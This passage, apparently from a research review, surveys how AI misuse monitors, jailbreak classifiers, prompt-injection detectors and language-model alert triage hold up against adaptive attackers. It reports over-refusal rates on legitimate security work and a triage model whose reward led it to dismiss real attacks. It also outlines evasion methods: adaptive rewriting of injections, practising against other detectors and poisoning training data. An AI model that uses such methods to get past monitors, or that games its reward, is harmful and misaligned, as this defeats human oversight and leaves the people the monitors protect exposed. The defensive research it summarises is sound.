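Sharma and colleagues then built a version that needed less computation and raised far fewer false alarms. In automated tests, jailbreak attempts succeeded 86% of the time against a model without classifiers and 4.4% of the time against a model with them. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant.

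The prototype went thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak, but the small rise in refusals was measured on a different version, whose rules covered only chemical weapons. With the prototype's wider set of rules, classifiers built with the same methods refused about 1.74% of traffic. The automated tests included kinds of jailbreak that the classifiers had not trained on, but the prompts were fixed and could not adapt to the monitor.

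### Five days in public

In February 2025, the public could try to attack a more usable version of the system. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the paper, reports on this week-long demonstration, which used eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 conversations with the system and spent roughly 3,700 hours on it.

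Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal. An automated grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough. Someone trying to make a weapon would probably have needed longer, because they would have had to test the instructions in practice.

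Anthropic also changed the rewards on the third day, announcing $10,000 for the first person to pass every level and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The first success came three days later. It is impossible to tell whether the monitor held for five days because it was hard to beat or because people had little reason to beat it before the third day.

Anthropic deliberately kept the classifiers unchanged during the demonstration so that participants could look for weaknesses in one set. It said that in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and update the monitor if they had found a weakness. The demonstration measured how long attackers needed to get past the classifiers but did not test this kind of response.

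### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic responded after attackers got past its earlier classifiers. Some of the attacks worked because one classifier saw only the request and the other saw only the answer, and the request and answer each looked harmless alone. Anthropic then built an "exchange classifier" that reads both together. It was more robust but took 50% more compute to run.

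Screening in two stages reduced the compute required. A lightweight classifier screens everything, and a better one examines only what the first flags. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers that the guarded model computes internally while it writes. Because the model has already computed those numbers, the probe needs almost no extra compute. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

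Stacking monitors helps only if they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. They found that the probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. A probe and a classifier together also let fewer attacks through than two classifiers did.

People then attacked each version in turn. The table shows the number of serious vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

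| System | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the last row is based on a single vulnerability. If the final system were as easy to beat as the two-stage system before it, there would be a 48% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. If it were no better than the earlier system, the chance would be about 12%. These calculations assume that every attempt had the same chance of success, which is a generous assumption because the questions and rewards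 also changed between programmes.

Universal jailbreaks, which could get answers to all eight questions, also became rarer. Participants found four against the earlier system, after a self-reported average of 27 hours, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none against the two-stage system, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. This is a reason for caution about the final system, even though nobody found a universal jailbreak against it in an estimated 1,736 hours.

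Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05% with the new system. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the earlier system for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. Against that baseline, the reduction is about a third. The 0.05% figure comes from a month in which the new monitor scored live traffic in the background, and it includes any real attacks among the flagged requests.

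A jailbroken model can also be less useful to an attacker than an unrestricted one. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions dropped from 74% to 49% under one jailbreak and to 32% under another. Even an attacker who gets past the monitor may therefore get poor advice. The researchers don't find this very reassuring, because the difference between the two jailbreaks suggests that someone could find one that reduces accuracy less.

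This sequence is the closest published test here to the real contest between monitors and adaptive attackers. Anthropic changed the monitor in response to what attackers had found, and people then had a chance to adapt to the new version. The falling rate of vulnerabilities is some evidence that the changes did more than block old attacks. But there were only four versions, and Anthropic chose when to stop, so it is unclear whether the monitor will hold up or whether attackers will get past it after another year of practice.

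### Multiplying a few observed attacks

In rapid response, defenders accept that attackers will find jailbreaks, so they concentrate on blocking each one soon after it appears. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a defender can learn from very few examples. Anthropic follows the same approach when it has a language model write variations on a reported jailbreak.

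In one study, the defender saw one successful example of each of six published jailbreak strategies. A separate language model summarised how each example worked and wrote up to 1,000 similar attacks aimed at different forbidden requests. The defender retrained an input classifier on these attacks and on harmless conversations.

Afterwards, new attacks using the same six strategies succeeded 99.6% less often. To imitate attackers who modify a blocked jailbreak, Peng and colleagues also tested the defender on an unseen variant of each strategy. These variants succeeded 93.6% less often.

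When the defender retrained on the observed jailbreaks alone, attacks of both kinds still succeeded about 12% of the time on average. Retraining with 1,000 generated examples per strategy reduced this to about 1.3%. The quality of the model that wrote the examples mattered less than their number, although using the strongest model led to about 40% fewer successful attacks than using the weakest.

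Filters that looked for specific text patterns did very well against new attacks that used the same strategies, but they lost much more of their advantage against the variants than other types of monitor did. A defender who tested these filters only on repeats of the original attack would have overestimated them.

Peng and colleagues fixed the variants in advance, so their experiment tested whether a monitor can catch up with existing attacks. No attacker probed the updated monitor and designed new attacks around what it missed. If a variant used to succeed half the time, a 93.6% reduction would lower its success rate to 3.2%, but an attacker who could try 20 unrelated variants would still have a 48% chance that at least one got through. The experiment also assumed that the defender can recognise a successful jailbreak after it happens. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how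 the defender responds may design attacks to exploit that response.

They say rapid response suits misuse in which each failure does limited harm. Barth and colleagues excluded catastrophic attacks from reactive security for much the same reason.

### Updating through successive waves

A monitor updated to block one new attack after another may get worse at handling earlier traffic. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *AdaptiveGuard* with Transurban, a toll-road operator that had built a customer-service assistant on a language model. They first tested LlamaGuard, a widely used open monitor. It blocked 72% of plainly worded unsafe requests, but only 50%, 20% and 12% when they disguised the same requests in three ways.

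Their own monitor is a small language model that classifies each prompt as safe or unsafe and measures how far the prompt lies from its training data. If the distance is large, the monitor treats the prompt as a possible new kind of attack and updates itself, changing only a small share of its parameters so that it keeps most of what it has learned.

Yang and colleagues tested a new monitor on ten published types of attack, presented in separate waves, one prompt at a time. The monitor reached its best performance on each type of attack after 2 to 38 updates, with a median of 2. LlamaGuard, updated in the same way, needed a median of 4. On ordinary prompts, the new monitor's F1 score (a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms) stayed at about 85%, compared with 80% for the best version of LlamaGuard.

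In the main experiment, each wave began with a fresh copy of the original monitor. Yang and colleagues also ran all ten waves through a single monitor without resetting it, and it learned to block every test attack of every type. But they scored each type after the monitor had trained on it, so the scores do not show whether the monitor still recognised the first type of attack after learning the tenth. A defender who keeps updating a monitor for years most needs to know this.

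The updates used only attacks that the monitor had already flagged as unusual. The attacks it missed, about one in twenty, were left out of both the training and the test, although these are the ones that would keep working in deployment.

The monitor can also mistake harmless prompts for new attacks because they look unusual. The published accuracy figures imply that this happened to about 3.5% of the 954 ordinary prompts. At that rate, a service that receives 10 million ordinary prompts a day would send about 350,000 of them to the update step, and somebody would have to stop the monitor from learning to treat them as dangerous. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by updating only on prompts they knew to be attacks.

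None of their attacks was adapted to the monitor either. Two updates is impressively few, but the attacks came from a list that did not depend on what the monitor learned.

### How long experts need

In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the safeguards of leading AI models, reported that its experts had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. For some models and kinds of request, however, the search was taking much longer. Experts needed 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. Computer Weekly reports that the time needed rose from minutes to several hours across several generations of models.

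These experts attacked new safeguards with skills they had built up on old ones, so the rise is better evidence of lasting improvement than any fixed set of attacks could provide. The rise doesn't apply to every developer, though. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement, says protection still varies between companies.

It may not be permanent, either. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Hours of expert time are a poor measure of how hard an attack is when a computer does most of the searching.

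Monetary cost is easier to compare across people and machines. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates, published in July, differ by more than a factor of 100. FAR.AI jailbroke both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of its attacks worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000.

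An attacker will usually choose the cheapest model that is good enough, so a strong monitor on one model may only shift misuse to another. If the estimate is right and finding a universal jailbreak now costs more than $14,000, the lower bounties Anthropic offered in 2025 would not cover the search.

### Estimating the exposure share

The exposure share, d / (s + d), depends on how long attackers take to find a vulnerability (s) and how long the defender takes to fix it (d). None of these tests measured both for the same deployed system. The best available substitute for a measured d is Anthropic's 2025 estimate that it could often fix a vulnerability in 1 to 10 days.

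In the public demonstration, the universal jailbreak appeared on the sixth or seventh day, so it took between five and seven days to find. If Anthropic had then needed one day to close it, and each later jailbreak had taken as long to find and close, a universal jailbreak would have been available 12.5% to 17% of the time, which is within the 10% to 20% implied by Anthropic's expectation for its protected models. If each fix had taken ten days, one would have been available 59% to 67% of the time.

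AISI's fortyfold improvement looks less impressive by this measure. Suppose the expert time rose from 10 to 400 minutes, and the defender needs a day to close each jailbreak. Against a team that searches around the clock, the exposure share falls only from 99% to 78%, because the search is still much shorter than the repair. The defender would then gain more by cutting the repair to an hour, lowering the share to 13%.

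For Anthropic's 2026 system, the number of attackers matters as much as the monitor does. The one participant who found a serious vulnerability reported spending 30 hours on it. But that counts only the successful search. All the participants together spent about 1,736 hours, and this total is a better guide to how often somebody will succeed. If people work eight hours a day:

| People searching | Days to find a serious vulnerability | Exposure share if closing takes 1 day | Exposure share if closing takes 10 days |
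|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 217 | 0.5% | 4% |
| 10 | 22 | 4% | 32% |
| 100 | 2.2 | 32% | 82% |

The same monitor could be open almost never or most of the time, depending on how many people want to get past it. These figures are rough because they rest on only one vulnerability, and the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 300 to nearly 70,000 hours. That vulnerability was not universal, so the share of time the monitor is open to universal jailbreaks should be lower. However, Anthropic learned of the attack at once through the bounty programme, and a private attacker would keep it secret, which would make d longer.

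### What legitimate users pay

A monitor that refuses 0.05% of all requests can still refuse specialists' requests at a much higher rate. If one request in a thousand comes from someone doing legitimate work in a sensitive field, refusing a fifth of those requests adds only 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate.

*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), published by the research group Scale Labs, analyses 2,390 real exchanges between language models and students in a US competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them outright, and some other answers were too vague to use.

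The refusals fell mostly on the work that matters in an attack:

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Strengthening a system's defences | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Reading logs | 0% |

Vocabulary seems to explain much of this pattern. The models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a request containing words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload". Saying the work was authorised did not help. When the researchers removed such statements from refused requests, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

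A monitor has reason to ignore claims of authorisation, since an attacker can easily make them. But the models in Campbell's data counted such claims against the user, which is worse than ignoring them. Refusing requests because of their vocabulary is also a bad way to stop adaptive adversaries, who have time to reword them, and it blocks users such as a student trying to save a failing server, who is unlikely to think of rewording.

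The 12.2% measures how models trained to be cautious behave, not the effect of retraining a separate classifier. The clearest evidence on retraining is still Anthropic's updated classifier, which wrongly blocked more biology questions than the previous version. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues found that their less compute-intensive classifiers affected chemistry questions more noticeably than ordinary traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did.

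Developers can update a classifier without making it refuse requests much more often. Cunningham and colleagues' final system refused less traffic than the one it replaced, and the retrained classifier in Peng and colleagues' experiment barely raised the refusal rate for ordinary conversations. But both results are averages over general traffic. To see how an update affects the biologists, chemists and security staff whose legitimate requests most resemble attacks, a developer has to measure refusals for those groups separately.

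### Misuse that no single request reveals

Some misuse, like the click farm's, is visible only across many requests, which may come from different accounts, so a defender has to keep records and compare them. This is difficult when the developer has agreed not to retain any of a customer's conversations, as it has with some businesses.

Anthropic has started to address this gap. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the company's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards had entered public beta for such customers. The system looks for misuse of Claude spread across many requests, while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage.

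Under this arrangement, the customer, rather than Anthropic, may be the first to see an attack and may decide whether it was real. If the conversations never leave the customer's storage, Anthropic may also receive fewer examples for retraining, and an attack that one company has learned to recognise could still work against another.

Developers also publish reports on the misuse they have found, such as Anthropic's 2025 accounts of the ransomware seller and the state-sponsored group. These reports are good evidence that particular kinds of attack happen, but much weaker evidence about whether monitors are keeping pace, because they include only what the developer detected and chose to publish. If a company reports 30 cases one year and 60 the next, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have become twice as good at finding it.

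Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations would help detect common kinds of misuse but not rare ones. If reviewers read 10,000 of these conversations and found no misuse, they could be 95% confident that misuse made up less than about 0.03% of unflagged conversations. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, about 3,000 cases could still go undetected every day.

A developer could estimate how many cases its detectors miss by comparing two that work in different ways. If one finds 40 cases, the other finds 50, and 20 cases appear on both lists, then the second detector has found half of what the first one found. If it also finds half of all cases, the total is about 100, and the two together have found 70 and missed about 30. The estimate is too low if both detectors tend to catch the same easy cases, and it leaves out any attacker who has learned to get past both.

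## Evidence from intrusion and prompt-injection detection

Malware collections that record when each sample appeared let researchers measure how quickly a fixed detector goes out of date. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) used 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, a tenth of them malicious. Researchers had commonly mixed apps from all dates, so a detector could train on apps newer than those it was tested on. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained detectors only on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, the F1 score fell from 0.91 to 0.58 for one well-known detector and from 0.83 to 0.32 for another.

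Keeping the data in date order also changed which detector looked best. A neural network had the highest average score over the two years, 0.64, but a simpler detector beat it for the first few months. A defender who retrains often might therefore prefer the simpler one.

Even these tests were easier than real use. Pendlebury and colleagues left out doubtful apps that only a few antivirus products flagged, about 13% of the source collection. Their data also stopped at the end of 2016, partly because antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle. A defender who retrains every month has to use labels that may still change.

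Spam filters age too, although those that Brückner and Scheffer trained to anticipate spammers' changes held up better on later email.

### What retraining recovers and what labels cost

A detector can keep ranking files well while its false alarms multiply. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) trained a detector on three months of Windows malware and ran it on the following eleven months. A randomly chosen malicious file still scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 99.8% of the time. But Canale had set the cutoff to flag 0.1% of harmless files, and in two of the months it flagged 0.35% and 0.62%. Reviewers would have had up to about six times as many false alarms as intended.

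Malware from families absent from the detector's training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of the monthly total. The detector caught 70% to 96% of this malware, compared with 97% to 99% of malware from families in its training data. With monthly retraining, overall detection stayed between 96% and 99.5%.

Defenders may not need to retrain their models on a fixed schedule. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares three policies in 400 experiments: never retraining, retraining at regular intervals, and retraining only when a statistical test detects a change in the incoming data. Models retrained only after a detected change were much more accurate than those never retrained and only slightly less accurate than those retrained regularly.

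Labelling is usually the larger expense. In active learning, the standard method, experts label a selection of new samples and the defender retrains the detector on them. *Trident* (2026) describes this as effective but slow and costly. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) combines it with semi-supervised learning, in which the detector labels some samples itself. On Android and Windows malware, the combination did about as well as full retraining and cut labelling costs by up to 90%.

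However, *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended edition of the Android work, found that classifiers may remain inconsistent over time even with retraining. All these experiments replay recorded malware, whose creators were trying to get past the antivirus products of their day. The results therefore show how fast attacks change in general, but not how attackers would respond to the detector being tested.

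### Detecting planted instructions

Prompt injection allows a more direct test, because researchers can run an automated attacker against the detector itself. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) describes a detector that screens text before an AI agent reads it, scoring each sentence and removing those that look like planted instructions.

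The difficulty is that the same sentence can be harmless in one place and malicious in another. An instruction to pay a bill belongs in the text if the user asked the agent to pay bills, but not if the user asked for a summary of a web page. The detector therefore works in three steps:

1. An encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, encodes the sentence alone.
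2. The encoder processes the user's request and the whole document twice, once with the sentence and once without. The difference between the two results represents what the sentence adds in context.
3. A small neural network reads both lists and estimates the probability that the sentence is malicious.

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on two collections of agent tasks, AgentDojo and the longer, more complex AgentDyn. They generated the detector's training data from AgentDojo examples, so AgentDyn is the better test of how it handles unfamiliar tasks. The fixed attacks used the same standard wording against every defence. In the adaptive attacks, a language model rewrote each injection over six rounds, using feedback on whether each attempt had worked. The agent in the main tests ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model.

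| Test | Attacks that succeed, no defence | Attacks that succeed, with detector | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, no attack | – | – | 65.8% | 57.6% |
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks | 59.6% | 0.0% | 43.3% | 50.6% |
| AgentDojo, adaptive attacks | 52.5% | 8.0% | 42.1% | 49.1% |
| AgentDyn, no attack | – | – | 46.7% | 36.7% |
| AgentDyn, fixed attacks | 50.0% | 3.5% | 35.7% | 27.3% |
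| AgentDyn, adaptive attacks | 35.1% | 8.6% | 30.3% | 18.5% |

On AgentDojo, an agent under attack completed more tasks with the detector than without it, presumably because fewer injections diverted the agent. On AgentDyn, it completed fewer with the detector, apparently because removing harmless sentences hurt performance more than blocking attacks helped. Running the detector added almost no time.

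### What the static-to-adaptive difference measures

The rise in attack success on AgentDojo, from 0% with fixed attacks to 8% with adaptive ones, combines the effect of adaptation with a difference in the attacks' basic strength. When there was no defence, the adaptive attacks succeeded less often than the fixed ones.

A fairer comparison is the share of otherwise successful attacks that the detector prevents. This share falls from 100% for fixed attacks to 85% for adaptive ones on AgentDojo, and from 93% to about 75% on AgentDyn. The AgentDyn drop is larger than the rise in successful attacks from 3.5% to 8.6% suggests. For PIGuard, an earlier detector, the share falls from 100% to 49% on AgentDojo and from 92% to 49% on AgentDyn. Both detectors scored 100% against the fixed attacks on AgentDojo, so that test alone would not have shown a difference between them.

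A third defence, Progent, restricts what the agent can do. It lost almost no protection when attackers adapted, probably because rewording an instruction does not change the permissions needed to carry it out. But with Progent, the agent completed only 6.7% of AgentDyn tasks when nobody was attacking.

The adaptive test approximates an attacker's best response to a fixed detector and roughly measures how much damage that response does. Because the detector was never retrained on the rewritten attacks, the test cannot show whether further rounds of attack and retraining would settle into a stable outcome or keep cycling.

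### What adversarial training added

Liu and colleagues also trained the detector on attacks altered in one of two ways. In the first, they directly changed the numbers the encoder produced, in whatever direction most misled the current detector, even if no real sentence would produce the result. In the second, a language model paraphrased the malicious sentences without seeing how the detector responded. The two methods performed similarly, though paraphrasing usually preserved slightly more of the agent's usefulness.

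The results depended on how much weight the altered attacks had in training. These are the figures for paraphrasing:

| Weight on altered attacks | AgentDojo: adaptive attacks that succeed | AgentDojo: tasks completed, no attack | AgentDyn: adaptive attacks that succeed | AgentDyn: tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 57.6% | 8.6% | 36.7% |
| 1% | 3.8% | 50.5% | 6.5% | 26.1% |
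| 5% | 0.0% | 41.7% | 1.6% | 3.3% |

Liu and colleagues describe the loss of performance from stopping every adaptive attack on AgentDojo as modest, but the number of tasks the agent completed fell by more than a quarter. On AgentDyn, the same setting made the agent almost useless. The smaller differences on AgentDyn may be due to chance. For example, a looser cutoff, which removes fewer sentences, should have helped the agent when nobody was attacking it, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 36.7% to 23.3%.

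Even such crude training attacks helped against an attacker who adapts. Vorobeychik had reported a similar result for malicious PDF files at the National Academies workshop in 2019. Training on unrealistic simulated evasions made one detector almost fully robust to a realistic attack, although it became less accurate on ordinary files. A second detector was only about 70% robust, but this rose to 100% when his team stopped the simulated attacker from altering the few features the malware needed to work.

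### Language models that triage alerts

Intrusion detectors raise more alerts than analysts can read, so some companies want a language model to close the false ones. Canale tested this in a simulated company with 200 employees, about 415,000 log events a day and 26 types of attack. In one two-day run, the detectors found 39 of 73 attacks. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, then cut false alarms from 32.7 a day to 2.7, but it also closed every alert for 17 of the 39 attacks. The more capable Gemini 4 left 3.3 false alarms a day and closed every alert for 12 attacks.

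These losses occurred without any attempt to deceive the models. The second stage lost between 31% and 44% of the attacks that reached it, compared with the 1% assumed for a second monitor in the earlier false-alarm example.

Canale then had another language model play an intruder who could change some of the text in the logs. After each attempt, the intruder received only the triage model's verdict, then tried again. The percentages below exclude attacks that the triage model had already closed on its own.

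| | Flash-Lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed before the attacker changed anything | 19 of 46 | 4 of 28 |
| Closed after 1 attempt | 22% | 17% |
| Closed within 4 attempts | 37% | 17% |
| Closed within 8 attempts | 56% | Not tested |
| Closed within 4 attempts, with safeguard | 22% | 8% |
| Closed within 8 attempts, with safeguard | 30% | Not tested |

Flash-Lite wrongly closed 34 of the 46 attacks (74%), including 19 it closed unprompted. If attempts were independent, a 22% chance of success per attempt would rise to 87% after eight attempts. Retrying helped less than that, evidently because some attacks were much harder to disguise than others.

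The safeguard is a fixed rule that lets the model close an alert only if the model reports at least 90% confidence and a separate risk score is below 0.9. Canale's complete system also sends the riskiest alerts to analysts without consulting the model. Over three simulated periods, the system detected 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of the detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's decision. Gemini 4 reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without dismissing any of the other 25, but it dismissed four attacks in three later periods.

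An adaptive attacker also failed to hide any of seven attacks from the complete system. In two cases the model closed the alert the attacker was targeting, but the same intrusion had set off another alert that the attacker could not influence. Seven attacks are too few to be reassuring, since an attacker who succeeds 35% of the time would still fail all seven times about one time in twenty.

### Attack types absent from training

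New types of attack reduced detection more than retrying did. Canale tuned the detection rules on 16 types of attack and wrote the other ten afterwards. The complete system detected 113 of 128 attacks of the familiar types (88%) but only 14 of 81 attacks of the new types (17%). The safeguards around the language model could not help, because most of the new attacks never produced an alert for the model to assess.

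A small language model that Canale trained for triage had a similar weakness. After training without the ten new types, it wrongly closed 36% of the alerts it received about them, compared with 11% for familiar types. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good decisions, made this worse in all six runs, raising the rate for new types to between 43% and 86%.

The reward may explain why. The model received 1 for closing a false alarm and −1 for closing a real attack. Sending an alert for review received 0.5 if it was an attack and 0 otherwise. If the probability of an attack is p, the expected reward is 1 − 2p for closing the alert and 0.5p for review, so closing has the higher expected reward whenever p is below 0.4. A model would probably assign a low p to unfamiliar attacks. Canale treats this explanation as a hypothesis. Making the penalty for closing an attack five times as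 large helped in one run but not in another. A second round of ordinary training on labelled examples worked better, reducing wrongful closures to 13% for new attack types and 2% for familiar ones.

These results all come from a single author's simulation, in which every system keeps complete logs. Canale regards the positive results as best cases. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the same detectors caught testers posing as intruders only once, even when allowed 100 false alarms a day.

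### What a failed probe costs

Most attempts to mislead the triage models backfired. The model classified the activity as malicious in 85% of attempts against Flash-Lite and 81% against Gemini 4. Canale points out that this kind of probing creates noise that defenders can treat as a signal.

The 56% success rate within eight attempts doesn't account for penalties for failure, because the experiment let the attacker retry without any. Suppose an intruder gains 1 by hiding an attack and loses c when an attempt fails. With a 22% chance of success, the average gain per attempt is 0.22 − 0.78c, which is negative once c exceeds about 0.28. The equivalent threshold for the coin toss in the two-route game is 0.82. If a monitor stops most first attempts, a much smaller penalty is therefore enough to deter further ones, provided that someone acts on the failures and connects them to the same intruder.

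Intruders can avoid some of the consequences of failed attempts by practising elsewhere. *Trident* cites evidence that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools, where failure matters little. Practice against one monitor can also help against another. Canale tested text that the attacker had developed against the two Gemini models on one of the small trained models. That model wrongly closed 5 of 34 attacks without the text, and 11 when the attacker could choose the most effective version of the text for each attack.

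The experiment also helped the attacker by revealing each verdict, which a real intruder would seldom see. On the other hand, Canale used a small model as the attacker and limited it to eight attempts. The 56% is best read as the result of a few well-informed attempts by an attacker of limited skill.

### Attackers who write the training data

Retraining a monitor gives attackers a second target, its training data, because they write part of that data. At the National Academies workshop, Wenke Lee described how his team misled a computer worm detector by sending fake traffic alongside a real attack, which corrupted its training data. Security researchers call this data poisoning. Its effects appear only after the defender retrains, so testing the current monitor will not reveal it.

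Even without deliberate poisoning, a monitor's mistakes can be passed on through its training data. Suppose a defender receives 10,000 new samples a month, and experts label 1,000 while the current monitor labels the other 9,000. If the monitor misses an attack among those 9,000, the attack enters the training data as a harmless example, and the next monitor learns to let it through. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* warns that semi-supervised learning can reinforce existing errors in this way. Using up to 90% fewer labels therefore gives attackers more opportunities to influence the monitor.

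Detectors that learn what is normal from recent activity have a related weakness, since they learn an intruder's activity as normal if the intruder is already present. Corrupted data also undermines the regret guarantees, which hold for any sequence of attacks but assume that the defender records each loss correctly. If poisoned labels mark successful attacks as harmless, measured regret can be low while real losses grow. The attackers studied by Gan and colleagues similarly led a defender to learn the wrong payoffs.

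Defenders can generate their own training data instead of relying on attackers for it, as Liu and colleagues did for their detector and Anthropic does from its written rules, but generated attacks may not resemble real ones. Defenders can also test every retrained monitor on data that outsiders cannot influence. Canale's simulator can run such a test each night and fail a new version if any main measure is more than three standard deviations worse than usual. This should catch poisoning that weakens detection of known attacks, but not poisoning that only weakens detection of attacks missing from the test.

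### Four differences between misuse and intrusion

Misuse and intrusion detection differ on four points that affect which theoretical results apply.

| | Misuse by customers | Intrusion into a network |
|---|---|---|
| What feedback attackers get | Immediate, since the answer arrives or it does not | Usually indirect, unless they can practise elsewhere |
| What a failed attempt costs | Little, unless accounts are hard to replace | Possibly the way in and the tools used |
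| When the defender learns of a success | Perhaps never, although the requests are on record | Often late, once investigators find traces |
| Whether one success is survivable | Yes for spam and fraud, perhaps not for weapons | Yes for one infected laptop, perhaps not for stolen model parameters |

People who misuse an AI system get immediate feedback on each attempt, which puts them close to the commitment case, where the attacker knows the defender's strategy before acting. They can also respond quickly, which increases the defender's losses when the two sides keep adapting to each other. Randomising which alerts analysts read works better against an intruder who cannot see which ones they chose.

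How well randomising works also depends on how much an attacker loses by failing. At the workshop, Sven Krasser of the security company CrowdStrike contrasted phishing with network intrusion. A phisher can send many emails cheaply and learns directly which ones work. An intruder has to be more careful, because a defender who detects the intrusion learns how it was done and which weaknesses it used. The loss is especially large if nobody else knew about a weakness. When accounts are free, misuse resembles phishing, and attackers can keep trying until they get past a random defence.

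The third point matters for no-regret learning, which requires an measure of the loss from each attack. In Canale's simulation, analysts who reviewed every alert contained 32 attacks, with a median time of 28.7 minutes. Automatic containment took 8.9 minutes but contained only 17, and two of its 16 daily actions affected innocent activity. These times cover only detected attacks, and working out who was responsible can take much longer, as it did after the attack on Hugging Face.

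Averages are useful only when the defender can survive individual losses, as Barth and colleagues require for reactive security. Bulk fraud meets this condition, and its victims often report it, so no-regret methods suit it fairly well even when attackers can retry easily. These methods may suit requests for help with a weapon poorly, because the attacker sees the answer immediately, can often retry easily, and may do irreversible harm before anyone notices.

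Prompt injection is technically a form of intrusion, but it often resembles phishing. Someone who plants instructions in emails or web pages can try many versions with little effort, and knows that one has worked when the agent does what they wanted. The damage from one success depends largely on what the agent is allowed to do. A company can treat occasional successes as a running cost if the agent can spend at most $50 without asking its user, but a detector that lets 8% of adaptive attacks through is not enough protection for an agent that can empty a bank account.
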